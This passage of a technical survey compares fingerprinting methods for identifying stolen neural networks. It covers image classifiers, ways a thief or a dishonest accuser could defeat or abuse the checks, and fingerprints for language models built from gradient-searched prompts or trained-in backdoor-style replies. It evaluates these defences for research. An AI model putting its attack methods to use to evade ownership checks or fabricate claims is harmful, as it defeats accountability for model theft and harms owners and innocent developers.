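Crossing many boundaries matters more than having a chain. Chains that crossed only one boundary could do worse than UAP's single points, and results improved sharply as the number of classes rose from two to six. This may be partly because the points before the first boundary still have the picture's original label, so almost any accurate model agrees with them. These points can be a large share of a chain with one boundary but are only a few of the points in a chain with ten. Chain length mattered less. On CIFAR-100 the AUC stayed at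 1.0 for lengths from 20 to 180, then fell to 0.942 at 320, where the steps became so small that some chains never crossed a boundary.

The main drawback is the number of queries. Xu and colleagues used 100 chains of 40 points each, or 4,000 queries per model. An owner may have to pay for each query, and the volume could alert the thief. At 200 queries, the limit in the IrisFP tests, an owner could check only five such chains, so the share of matching chains could take only six values. That may be one reason why ADV-TRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.799 in those tests.

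### Where all the classes nearly tie

IrisFP changes where the fingerprints lie. For a model with $C$ classes, Geng and colleagues choose a target class at random and look for an input on which the protected model's probabilities are

$$p(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{C} + b, \qquad p(\text{each other class}) = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{C} + b\right)}{C - 1}$$

The bias $b$ sets the margin, which is the gap between the target class's probability and the next highest. With ten classes and a bias of 0.3, the target class has a probability of 0.40 and each of the other nine has 0.067, so the margin is 0.33. A fingerprint beside a single boundary may also give the target class 0.40, but if one other class has 0.38 and the remaining eight share 0.22, the margin is only 0.02.

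The difference is as large in logits. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is 1.79 for the first input and 0.05 for the second. If a copy's logits all stay within 0.89 of the original's, the first input must keep its label, but a shift of 0.03 can be enough to change the second input's label. The first input has this protection without being deep inside the target class, where its uniqueness would be at risk.

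Geng and colleagues used a bias of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet. A smaller bias can still give the target class a larger lead when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100 the target class gets a probability of 0.11 and each of the others about 0.009, a gap of 2.5 logits, compared with 1.35 on CIFAR-10. But that lead has to hold against 99 other classes, and the largest upward shift among 99 logits will usually be bigger than the shift in any particular one.

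To find the input, IrisFP starts from a training picture and adjusts a small perturbation for 800 steps. It minimises the KL divergence between the model's output and the target distribution, plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Three further stages turn the result, called a seed, into a finished fingerprint.

IrisFP builds a group of variants from a seed by perturbing it slightly in several ways, and gives each variant its own random target class. The protected model might label five nearly identical pictures truck, frog, ship, cat and horse, while an independent model would tend to give all five the same label.

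The owner then keeps the groups that best separate nine reference copies from nine reference independent models. For each group, let $\mu_V$ and $\sigma_V$ be the mean and standard deviation of the matching rate among copies, and $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$ the same among independent models. The score is Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of the distance between two groups:

$$d = \frac{\mu_V - \mu_I}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_I^2\right)}}$$

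Finally, each group gets its own threshold:

$$\theta = \frac{\mu_V/\sigma_V + \mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_V + 1/\sigma_I}$$

Suppose copies match a group at an average rate of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $d$ is about 3.8 and the threshold is $(8+1)/(10+5) = 0.6$, so a suspect has to match at least three of the five pictures. The formula always puts the threshold the same number of standard deviations below the copies' average as above the independent models' average, which is two in this example.

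Geng and colleagues gave every method 200 queries and averaged over six kinds of attack. The AUCs for a ResNet-18, with the time each method took to make 200 fingerprints on CIFAR-100, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.721 | 0.471 | 0.726 | 59 s |
| UAP | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 4 h 40 min |
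| ADV-TRA | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.753 | 0.767 | 32 min |
| AKH | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.765 | 0.820 | 0.823 | 11 s |
| IrisFP | 0.893 | 0.916 | 0.940 | 0.854 | 0.874 | 1 h 2 min |

IrisFP also had the best overall score on all five datasets with a MobileNet-V2, and on Tiny-ImageNet with a ViT-B/16.

Its placement idea explains little of this. On CIFAR-10, the seeds alone reached an AUC of 0.691, below ADV-TRA, UAP and AKH and only slightly above IPGuard. Selecting the best seeds raised the AUC to 0.748. Groups with selection and one shared threshold reached 0.812, and the full method, which uses separate thresholds, reached 0.893. Most of the improvement therefore came from steps that use the reference models, and an owner could probably add some of these steps to other kinds of fingerprint.

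Small groups also work better. With 200 queries in total on CIFAR-100, 10 groups of 20 gave an AUC of 0.842, 40 groups of 5 gave 0.916, and 100 groups of 2 gave 0.872.

### Rehearsing with noise

An owner can imitate a thief's changes without training any copies by adding random noise to the protected model's weights while making the fingerprints, as in *Characteristic Examples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Each fingerprint starts as a random image, and gradient steps adjust it until the model confidently gives it a randomly chosen label. This needs no training data, and the finished image looks like static.

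At each step, the robust version adds a fresh random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every weight, so the image has to keep its label in many slightly different models. The last version also removes the image's lowest frequencies, because classifiers rely on them most and other people's models are likely to respond to them the same way.

Wang and colleagues tested 100 fingerprints from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The copies were pruned versions whose accuracy had dropped by less than 1 percentage point on average. The comparison model was a VGG-19, the most similar independent network they had. These are the percentages of fingerprints that matched:

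| Version | Copy with 40% of weights removed | VGG-19 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Noise on the weights | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Low frequencies removed | 69 | 16 | 53 |
| Both | 89 | 24 | 65 |

Noise made the fingerprints much more robust but also raised the match on VGG-19, while the filter mainly improved uniqueness. The table uses a noise level of $\delta = 0.001$. At 0.007, even the combined version matched VGG-19 on 98 of 100 inputs, so it was useless for telling the models apart.

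The combined version reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.87 for the plain one, but the test included only five pruned copies and seven independent networks. Wang and colleagues tested no fine-tuned, distilled or adversarially trained copies. Random noise is a reasonable stand-in for pruning, which changes many weights a little, but a poor one for distillation, which replaces all of them.

### Rehearsing with surrogate pools

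The more direct way to rehearse modification is to train copies and independent models and fit the fingerprints to them. This takes a lot of computation, because each independent model needs about as much training as the protected model. For CIFAR-100, IrisFP's nine independent reference models take 600 epochs each, or 5,400 in total, before the owner makes any copies. The hour in the table above is too short for that much training, so it probably covers only making the fingerprints, although Geng and colleagues count reference-model training as part of IrisFP's computation. They suggest downloading public models to use as the independent models, but Yang and colleagues, who developed LiteGuard, note that few such models exist in many fields.

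A small pool saves money but makes overfitting more likely, because the fingerprints can come to depend on quirks of the few models in it. Suppose the pool holds one protected ResNet-18 and one independent DenseNet-169. An input that only distinguishes ResNets from DenseNets would score well in training, but an owner who used it as a fingerprint would wrongly accuse any company with an independently trained ResNet.

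The risk grows with the number of values the owner adjusts at once. MetaV trains all its fingerprints together with one shared verifier, so using 100 fingerprints on CIFAR-100 means adjusting 307,200 pixel values plus the weights of a verifier with 10,000 inputs. This gives it many ways to separate a handful of models, most of which won't work on new models.

LiteGuard reduces this freedom by giving each fingerprint its own tiny verifier and training every pair separately. A verifier multiplies the model's outputs by one weight each, adds them up and squashes the sum to a number between 0 and 1. One pair has only 3,072 pixel values and 100 weights. At each training step, the owner draws one pirated model $P'$ and one independent model $I$ from the pools and adjusts the fingerprint $x$ and its verifier $v$ to reduce

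$$\mathrm{Loss} = -0.5\,\log v(P(x)) - \log v(P'(x)) - 1.5\,\log\big(1 - v(I(x))\big)$$

The weights 0.5 and 1 on the two pirated terms add up to the 1.5 on the independent one, so neither side dominates.

LiteGuard also enlarges the pools without extra training by using checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. For CIFAR-100, it takes one every 20 epochs from epoch 400 until training ends at epoch 600. Earlier checkpoints of the protected model count as pirated copies, and those of an independent model count as independent. In tests on two other tasks, checkpoints improved both LiteGuard and MetaV. The best ones came from the middle of training, because very early checkpoints behave almost randomly and very late ones are nearly identical.

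With one trained model in each pool, LiteGuard's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.936, compared with 0.845 for ADV-TRA, 0.752 for UAP, 0.708 for IPGuard and 0.676 for MetaV. Much of the gain comes from giving each fingerprint its own verifier. LiteGuard's AUC fell to 0.809 with MetaV's verifier, and MetaV's rose to 0.793 with LiteGuard's. LiteGuard's AUC was 0.906 when ten fingerprints shared one verifier and 0.853 when 50 did.

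MetaV's designers built it for large pools, so one model per pool is an unusually hard setting for it. On a task of predicting molecular properties, LiteGuard with two trained models per pool did about as well as MetaV with ten, and LiteGuard with five nearly matched MetaV with 30. MetaV can therefore work, but it needs about six times as much training as LiteGuard.

The checkpoints add variety but do not include the modifications a thief would make. In the one-model setting, the pirated pool contained no fine-tuned, pruned or distilled copies, and LiteGuard's lowest scores were against distilled copies, including an AUC of 0.534 on a protein task. The verifiers also use the model's full output, so a service that returns only the top label gives them much less information.

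### Starting from the model's own mistakes

A model's mistakes are better evidence of its origin than its correct answers. AKH, a method proposed by Godinot and colleagues, therefore starts from images that the protected model already misclassifies. Geng and colleagues describe its fingerprints as adversarial examples made from those images, while Yang and colleagues describe them as the misclassified images themselves.

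AKH came out of work by Godinot and colleagues that divides every fingerprinting method into its queries, its representation of the answers and its decision rule. UAP, for example, uses pairs of pictures as queries, an encoder's vector as the representation and a similarity score for the decision. The simplest representation is the unaltered answers. This division lets researchers change one part at a time, which is how the LiteGuard verifier tests showed where the gain came from.

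AKH performs well for how little computation it needs, and any more elaborate method should have to outperform it. Among the four older methods in the IrisFP tests, AKH and ADV-TRA each had the best overall AUC in five of the eleven combinations of network and dataset. AKH took 11 seconds to make 200 fingerprints on CIFAR-100, while ADV-TRA took 32 minutes, and AKH needs no surrogate pool.

Its weakness is that many independent models make the same mistakes between similar classes, which lowers its uniqueness. A thief who continues training on correctly labelled pictures of the same kind may also repair the mistakes the owner relies on. AKH's results vary more than IrisFP's, perhaps for these reasons. Geng and colleagues found that AKH was sometimes robust and sometimes unique, but not both at once. A very accurate model also offers few mistakes to choose from.

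### A guarantee for small weight changes

All of these designs rest on experiments, so a thief might find a change that nobody tried. In *IPCert*, Jiang, Fang and Gong (2023) wanted a guarantee that holds for every change to the weights up to a certain size, measured as the Euclidean distance between the weights of the original and modified models (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).

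IPCert applies randomized smoothing, a technique first developed to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. The owner takes the suspect's weights and makes 10,000 noisy versions, adding to every weight a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each noisy version labels the fingerprint, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The vote can't change if the thief moves the weights by less than

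$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The intuition is that a small move only slightly changes the cloud of noisy models, so a label that wins by a wide margin still wins.

Each fingerprint has a radius $r$. For a chosen distance $R$, the certified matching rate is the share of fingerprints that have the right label and a radius above $R$. Every copy within distance $R$ of the protected model is guaranteed to match at least that share, whatever technique the thief used. This guarantee relies on estimates of each fingerprint's probabilities, and each estimate has a 0.1 per cent chance of error.

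The guaranteed distance is tiny for fingerprints. Jiang and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.01$, because a network that wasn't trained with noise tolerates little of it. Even if all 10,000 noisy models agree, the bounds are about 0.9991 and 0.0009, and the radius is

$$r \approx \frac{0.01}{2}\,(3.11 + 3.11) \approx 0.031$$

In the paper's tests, fine-tuning moved the weights by 16.7 to 18.4 and distillation by 15.2 to 16.1, roughly 500 times the guaranteed distance. For watermarks, which the owner can train into the network along with noise, the paper used $\sigma = 1$. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covered every watermark input up to a distance of 1.25, still far less than fine-tuning or distillation moved the weights.

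The radius is much smaller than the noise because the guarantee has to cover the most harmful direction, which is far more dangerous than a random one. Noise of 0.01 on each of a ResNet-18's weights moves the whole set by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 33$, and random moves of that length left every CIFAR-10 fingerprint with its right label in the vote. Jiang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the secret inputs and changed the weights specifically to flip their labels. A move of length 2 brought the matching rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero with little loss of accuracy, whereas a fine-tuned copy that had moved 16.67 still had a matching rate of 65 per cent.

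The certificate does not cover distillation, because a student can have a different architecture, and then the distance between the two sets of weights is undefined. Even when the architectures match, weight distance is a poor measure of similar behaviour, because reordering the filters alone can move the weights a long way. A copy outside the certified radius may still match the fingerprints, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

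IPCert is also white-box, because the owner has to add noise to the suspect's weights. Jiang and colleagues added a term to IPGuard's loss that favours inputs whose labels stay the same when the weights are noisy, and this substantially raised the certified matching rate. The idea is similar to that of characteristic examples. It might also help a black-box owner, who could choose fingerprints this way and then check suspects with ordinary queries. Jiang and colleagues measured only the effect on the certificate, so the added term's benefit against fine-tuning or distillation remains untested.

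## How robustness is tested and what the tests leave out

Most of the scores reported so far come from one kind of test. Researchers make copies of the protected model, modified in several ways, train independent models, score every model with the fingerprints and report one AUC. AnaFP's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957.

### What one average hides

If every kind of attack produces the same number of copies, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for the separate attacks, so high AUCs on some attacks offset low ones on others. AnaFP scored 1.000 against pruned CIFAR-10 copies and 0.756 against distilled ones. A thief needs only one attack and will prefer one that works, so 0.756 is the better guide to what an owner can expect.

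Researchers also choose the mix of copies they test, which affects the overall AUC. AnaFP's AUCs against pruning, fine-tuning, adversarial training and the two attacks that end in fine-tuning average about 0.986. For an owner who expects three in four thieves to use distillation, AnaFP's overall AUC would be about 0.81.

The overall AUCs that Yang and colleagues report also seem to leave out the hardest attack, pruning followed by distillation, which they don't list in their description of the test set. On CIFAR-100, the AUCs for the six listed attacks average 0.893, the same as the published score, and including pruning followed by distillation would lower the average to 0.847. On MNIST, the six-attack average also matches the published score, 0.963, and including the seventh attack would lower it to 0.938. The CIFAR-10 figures don't match exactly, but the published 0.957 is closer to the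 six-attack average of about 0.95 than to the seven-attack average of 0.91.

### How often an accusation would be right

An owner can't tell from an AUC how many accusations would be false. For distilled CIFAR-10 copies, Yang and colleagues also give the share of copies and the share of independent models that each method flagged at a single threshold. The last column below applies those rates to a group of suspects in which one in 20 is a distilled copy.

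| Method | Copies flagged (%) | Independent models flagged (%) | Accusations that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 80 | 22 | 16 |
| ADV-TRA | 75 | 27 | 13 |
| UAP | 73 | 30 | 11 |
| GMFIP | 67 | 36 | 9 |
| AKH | 63 | 40 | 8 |
| IPGuard | 58 | 46 | 6 |
| MarginFinger | 57 | 47 | 6 |

If 50 of 1,000 suspects are copies and the other 950 are independent, AnaFP would flag 80 per cent of the copies (40) and 22 per cent of the independent models (209). Only 40 of the 249 flagged models, or 16 per cent, would be copies. Flagging suspects at random would be right 5 per cent of the time, and IPGuard and MarginFinger do little better than that.

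The false-positive rate does the most to lower the share of accusations that are right. If AnaFP flagged 1 per cent of the independent models and still caught 80 per cent of the copies, about 81 per cent of its accusations would be right. An owner can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but will then miss more copies. In every row of the table, the share of copies missed is close to the share of independent models flagged, which suggests that the researchers chose thresholds where the two error rates are about equal. They don't say how they chose the thresholds. If they used the test models, an owner who has to fix a threshold in advance would probably get somewhat worse results.

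The result also depends on whom the owner tests. If the owner tests only companies that already look suspicious, and half of them stole the model, 78 per cent of AnaFP's accusations would be correct. Owners therefore have good reason to treat a match as one piece of evidence, as Cao and colleagues do, and not to scan every model on the market.

Low false-positive rates are hard to measure with the usual test. With 120 independent models, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if a method flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5 per cent, and at that rate more than a third of the accusations in the example would be wrong. Geng and colleagues plot the share of copies caught at false-positive rates of 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent, which is more useful to an owner than an AUC. But 1 per cent of 120 models is about one model, so the result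 at that rate depends on a single model.

Results from larger test sets can be misleading too. Shao and colleagues report that FIT-Print flagged none of 144 independent models, whereas IPGuard flagged 30.6 per cent of them. These 144 are 48 networks counted three times each. Shao and colleagues trained four source models, made 12 copies of each (including an exact one), and treated the copies of the other three as independent of each source. Two of those three were also trained on a different task (classifying flowers instead of dogs, or the reverse), so their copies were unlikely to resemble the source model by accident. The zero rate therefore gives little indication of how often FIT-Print would wrongly flag a similar network that a competitor trained on similar pictures.

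### Which copies go into the test

Missing accuracy figures are a general problem, not one limited to the pruning and adversarial training results. Yang and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Shao and colleagues report no accuracy for any modified copy. Without it, readers can't tell whether a copy escaped detection only because the attack ruined the model, or was caught only because the attack barely changed it. Lukas and colleagues and Zong and colleagues reported accuracy for their distilled copies, so doing so isn't difficult.

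The choice of attacks is also a problem, because some methods are tested on the same kinds of attack that were used to design them. AnaFP's design uses fine-tuned and distilled copies of the model, IrisFP's also uses adversarially trained ones, and each method is then tested on all the kinds its design used. Two more of IrisFP's six test attacks end in fine-tuning, so pruning is the only one with no counterpart in its design. Geng and colleagues say they used three kinds of copy to save computation and because a real owner can't foresee every attack.

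Preparing for specific attacks doesn't explain much of AnaFP's result, since the method did very well against pruning and adversarial training, which its pool lacked, and badly against distillation, which its pool included. Yang and colleagues also tried a narrower pool, with only fine-tuned copies and only independent models that had the protected model's architecture. The AUC on CIFAR-10 was then 0.912, still better than any rival's. They narrowed both halves of the pool at once, so the experiment can't show how much the missing distilled copies mattered.

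IrisFP's adversarially trained reference copies may explain some of its lead against adversarial training. A fairer test would leave each kind of attack out of the design in turn and then test against it. This matters because conferrable examples survived distillation, which Lukas and colleagues had designed them to withstand, but failed against adversarial training, which the design left out.

In FIT-Print, the overlap between fitting and testing may be more direct. Shao and colleagues adjust its inputs on modified copies of the protected model. In one experiment they used between five and eight of the only 12 copies of each protected model, and they don't say whether they also tested on those copies. If they did, the 100 per cent detection rate partly measures how well the fingerprints fit the copies they were adjusted on.

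Nobody in these three papers searches for the strongest attack either. A thief would like to solve

$$\min_{A}\; \alpha_{A(P)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{acc}(P) - \mathrm{acc}(A(P)) \le \beta$$

Here $A$ is any modification of the protected model $P$, $\alpha$ is the matching rate and $\beta$ is the accuracy the thief is willing to lose, perhaps 3 percentage points. The thief can't compute $\alpha$ without the secret inputs, but can make substitute fingerprints with the published method and measure the matching rate on those. A researcher has the real fingerprints and could search directly, varying the learning rate, training length, size of the adversarial changes and order of attacks, and report the lowest matching rate among copies that stay within the accuracy limit.

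For most attacks in the AnaFP tests, the 20 copies differ mainly in their random seeds, so they show how much chance affects one version of the attack but not whether a better version would succeed. Geng and colleagues also varied hyperparameters, without saying which, and averaged the results. Small changes to an attack can matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues changed one setting of their frequency edit, IPGuard's matching rate fell from 72 to 39 per cent, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The AnaFP and IrisFP comparisons include neither that edit nor IPRemover, which was built to defeat fingerprints.

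### Attackers who know the method

The AnaFP and IrisFP papers test no adaptive attacker, but Shao and colleagues do, on FIT-Print.

Most fingerprints record whatever the protected model outputs, but FIT-Print fixes the fingerprint in advance. The owner picks a 256-bit target, in the main tests a 16 by 16 drawing of a file and a pen, and perturbs ordinary pictures until the model's outputs encode it. One version, FIT-ModelDiff, derives each bit from a pair of pictures, one perturbed and one left alone. The bit is 1 if the model's two outputs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. The other version, FIT-LIME, blanks out random parts of a picture, measures how uncertain the model becomes, and uses the results to estimate the importance of each of 256 regions. The sign of each region's importance gives one bit.

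The owner then counts the bits that a suspect model gets wrong. The bit error rate is the wrong share, and the owner treats the suspect as pirated if the rate is at or below a threshold $\tau$. To set $\tau$, Shao and colleagues imagine an independent model whose bits are coin flips, and require

$$\sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor 256\tau \rfloor} \binom{256}{d} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \le 10^{-9}$$

The sum is the chance that such a model gets at most $256\tau$ bits wrong. This gives $\tau = 0.316$, so a copy can get up to 80 bits wrong and still count as stolen.

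The researchers tried two attacks by fine-tuning. In the overwriting attack, the thief knows the method but neither the owner's pictures nor the target. He invents his own of both and trains the copy to produce his target. In the unlearning attack, the thief also knows the owner's target, which a public registry might reveal, and trains the copy away from it on pictures of his own. The bit error rates were:

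| State of the copy | FIT-ModelDiff | FIT-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Not attacked | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| Overwritten | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| Unlearned | 0.149 | 0.016 |

The worst result, 0.149, means about 38 of the 256 bits were wrong, well short of the 81 the thief needs. Shao and colleagues conclude that a thief who doesn't know the pictures can't destroy the fingerprint.

Two attacks are weak evidence for that. The paper doesn't give the learning rate or the length of the fine-tuning, so a reader can't tell whether the thief stopped early. It also reports no accuracy figures to show how much further he could have gone. Combining attacks might work better. The highest error rate on any ordinary modified copy was 0.227. If unlearning raised that copy's rate by 0.102, as it did in the table, the copy would reach 0.329 and escape detection. Shao and colleagues mention that a thief could instead alter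 the incoming queries, for example by preprocessing each picture, but they test only changes to the weights.

Keeping the fingerprint images secret helps the owner a lot. In the IPCert tests, an attacker who knew the images removed almost every match. Fine-tuning changed the weights about eight times as much and still left 65 per cent of the matches. An attacker who doesn't know the images has to move the whole decision boundary, with no guarantee of removing the matches, and the model loses more accuracy.

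Each test can expose the fingerprints, though, because the inputs pass through the suspect's servers, where the operator can log them and train against them. The owner then needs new fingerprints to test that company again, and some methods produce few. AnaFP's usual setting gave only 56 on CIFAR-10.

### When the accuser is the cheat

All these tests assume an honest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the owner as the attacker. In its set-up, an accuser gives a judge a model and a set of inputs with their expected labels, along with a timestamp showing that they existed before the suspect's model. The judge upholds the claim if the accuser's and suspect's models match on more than a threshold share of the inputs.

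A dishonest accuser needs inputs that most models get wrong in the same way. He trains his own model $F_A$ and a group $\mathcal{F}$ of other independent models, starts from an ordinary picture with true label $y$, and changes it to make this sum large:

$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(F_A(\hat{x}),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{Loss}\big(F(\hat{x}),\, y\big)$$

He then registers the altered picture with the wrong label his own model gives it. This reverses half of the method for making conferrable examples, which are meant not to fool independent models. On CIFAR-10, making 100 such inputs took about 14 minutes on one GPU, and training the ten extra models took about three hours.

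Liu and colleagues considered three ways for a judge to set the threshold. A lenient judge uses the highest matching rate found among independent models, a strict judge uses the lowest rate found among copies, and a middle course averages the rates of both groups. These are their results for conferrable examples, against suspects with a different architecture and different training data from the accuser's:

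| Suspect model | Lenient threshold (%) | Middle threshold (%) | Strict threshold (%) | False claim's matching rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Ten-class ImageNet classifier | 14.0 | 30.0 | 46.0 | 72.6 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 21.0 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 68.4 |

Every false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, beat even the strict threshold, although the researchers knew nothing about its architecture or training data. The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75.0 per cent accuracy could pass the middle threshold against a suspect model with 86.3 per cent, under all six ownership schemes in the study, most of which are watermarks. One of the watermarks withstood false claims under the strict threshold, which for that scheme was 100 per cent on two of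 the three datasets.

To catch heavily modified copies, the judge has to accept a low matching rate, which makes false claims easier. The strict thresholds in the table are high because the copies used to set them were only mildly modified, by fine-tuning the accuser's model on its own predictions. In Lukas and colleagues' tests, student models kept 15 per cent of their matches after adversarial training. Catching such copies would require a threshold below the 28 per cent that an independently trained CIFAR-10 model reached here by chance.

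The easy pictures that Shao and colleagues used to make false claims with ModelDiff also weakened Zest. On dog pictures, the average distance between the accuser's model and independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114. Genuine copies averaged 0.095, so the independent models were still slightly more distant. But a judge who set the threshold loosely enough to include the more heavily modified copies could easily accuse independent models too.

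Neither the AnaFP nor the IrisFP paper considers a dishonest owner. AnaFP's upper bound protects independent models only if the owner respects it. In IrisFP, the owner supplies the reference models and calculates each group's threshold from them, so a dishonest owner could choose models that make the thresholds low.

### How a judge could guard against false claims

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and test the accuser's inputs on them. If the inputs indicate that these models are stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. Each judge then has to do about as much training as an owner with a large surrogate pool. An accuser who files many claims could also learn how the judge's models behave and craft inputs that do not identify them as stolen, so the researchers recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

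A judge could also generate the fingerprints. This suits fingerprinting better than watermarking, because the owner can register only the model and the judge can generate the fingerprints when a dispute arises. If the judge used fresh inputs for each dispute, logging earlier ones would not help a thief. An accuser might still train the registered model in a way that produces misleading fingerprints. A cryptographic proof of correct computation could rule that out, but it would have to cover the whole training run, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

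The innocent company can defend itself with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the false claim's matching rate from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, below the middle threshold for conferrable examples, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent and made training take three to 30 times as long. An accuser can respond by making larger changes to the pictures.

To falsely claim ownership under FIT-Print, an attacker must make independently trained models reproduce a specific 256-bit target image, which is much harder than making them agree on any wrong answer. Shao and colleagues tested an attacker who optimised the test inputs on independent models as well as his own. The error rates on other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold for a match.

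The one-in-a-billion calculation behind that threshold treats an independent model's bits as coin flips, which would give an average error rate of 0.5. When the suspect returned only its top label, independent models averaged 0.369 for FIT-ModelDiff, about 94 wrong bits instead of 128, so their bits were clearly not random. No independent model fell below the threshold in that test, but the true chance of a false alarm must be higher than the formula gives. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims.

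Liu and colleagues' method also needs a trusted registry. None exists yet, and they knew of no model with a registered timestamp. Without a registry, the accuser can wait until the suspect's model is on sale, query it, and craft inputs that match that model and no other. The judge's own independent models would then fail to match, so the false claim would look genuine.

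## The same attacks on language models

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and adds it to the text. A fingerprint for such a model pairs a prompt with a reply, and the owner has to decide how much of the reply must match.

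If the expected reply is five tokens long and the protected model gives each one a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole reply 95 per cent of the time. If a thief's changes lower each probability to 0.8, the copy produces it only 33 per cent of the time. An owner who can make the service always pick the most likely token avoids this loss. The reply then changes only if another token becomes more likely than the expected one at some step, so each of the five steps has its own logit margin.

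Text outputs also help the owner, because a few matches can be convincing. Two ten-class classifiers agree by chance on many inputs, but an independent language model has almost no chance of answering an odd question with one particular random word.

### Which evidence needs the weights

Researchers recognise copies of a language model by prompts that draw a distinctive reply, replies the owner trained into the model, or statistics of its weights and activations (the signals passed between its layers).

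| Evidence | How the owner gets it | Access needed to the suspect | Works for a model that has already leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found prompts | Searches for prompts that make the unchanged model reply oddly | Queries | Yes |
| Trained-in replies | Changes the weights so that secret prompts draw fixed replies | Queries | No |
| Weight or activation statistics | Computes them from the finished model | Weights or activations | Yes |

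Found prompts are the counterpart of the adversarial pictures used for classifiers. Finding them is harder because a token, unlike a pixel, can't change slightly. The usual method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the expected reply more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The prompts tend to look like gibberish. TRAP's prompts make the model answer with a chosen number, and ProFLingo's make it give wrong answers to common-sense questions, such as where the sun rises.

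Strictly speaking, replies trained into a model are watermarks rather than fingerprints. Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to "decrypt" secret messages, and Chain&Hash trains it to answer unusual questions with random words.

Statistics of weights or activations can't be used to test a model when the company running it sells only its outputs. But many language models circulate as downloadable files, as the leaked miqu-1-70b did, so white-box tests are more practical for them than for image classifiers.

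### Fine-tuning

In one test, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and instructions wiped out trained-in replies almost completely. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAP-SM*, a different group from the designers of ADV-TRA, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 52,000 examples from a dataset called Alpaca, 6,000 from ShareGPT and 15,000 from Dolly. The table gives the percentage of fingerprints that still drew the expected reply:

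| Method | Evidence | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Trained in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain&Hash | Trained in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UTF | Trained in | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| TRAP | Found | 33 | 5 | 37 |
| ProFLingo | Found | 74 | 66 | 54 |
| RAP-SM | Found | 46 | 67 | 58 |

RAP-SM, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, looks for prompts that work on several relatives of the protected model at once. For each of 24 questions $x$, it searches for a suffix $p$ that makes a chosen wrong answer likely by minimising

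$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}(x \,\|\, p) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_j(x \,\|\, p)$$

Here $\|$ means joining two texts, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the loss on the protected model and each $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss on one relative. The two relatives were a chat version and a Chinese version of Llama-2-7B. Unlike the earlier surrogate pool, this one has no independent models, so the search does not discourage prompts that would also work on unrelated models.

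RAP-SM, which also uses related models, did not clearly beat ProFLingo, which uses only the protected model. ProFLingo averaged 65 per cent across the three datasets and RAP-SM averaged 57. RAP-SM did better on two models that other developers had built from Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna, a chatbot, it kept 58 per cent of its fingerprints and ProFLingo kept 30. On WizardMath, a mathematics model, RAP-SM kept 63 per cent and ProFLingo kept 54. RAP-SM started below 100 per cent because its search failed for some questions.

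Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, found the opposite for trained-in replies. Fine-tuning marked models on Alpaca-GPT4, a similar set of instructions, removed none of the fingerprints made by Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain&Hash or Implicit Fingerprint.

How firmly the owner trained the replies into the model may explain much of the difference. Nasery and colleagues note that later fine-tuning removes a secret reply more easily if the model initially gave it with less confidence. The length and learning rate of the thief's training also matter, as they do for classifiers, so neither 0 nor 100 per cent is typical of trained-in replies in general.

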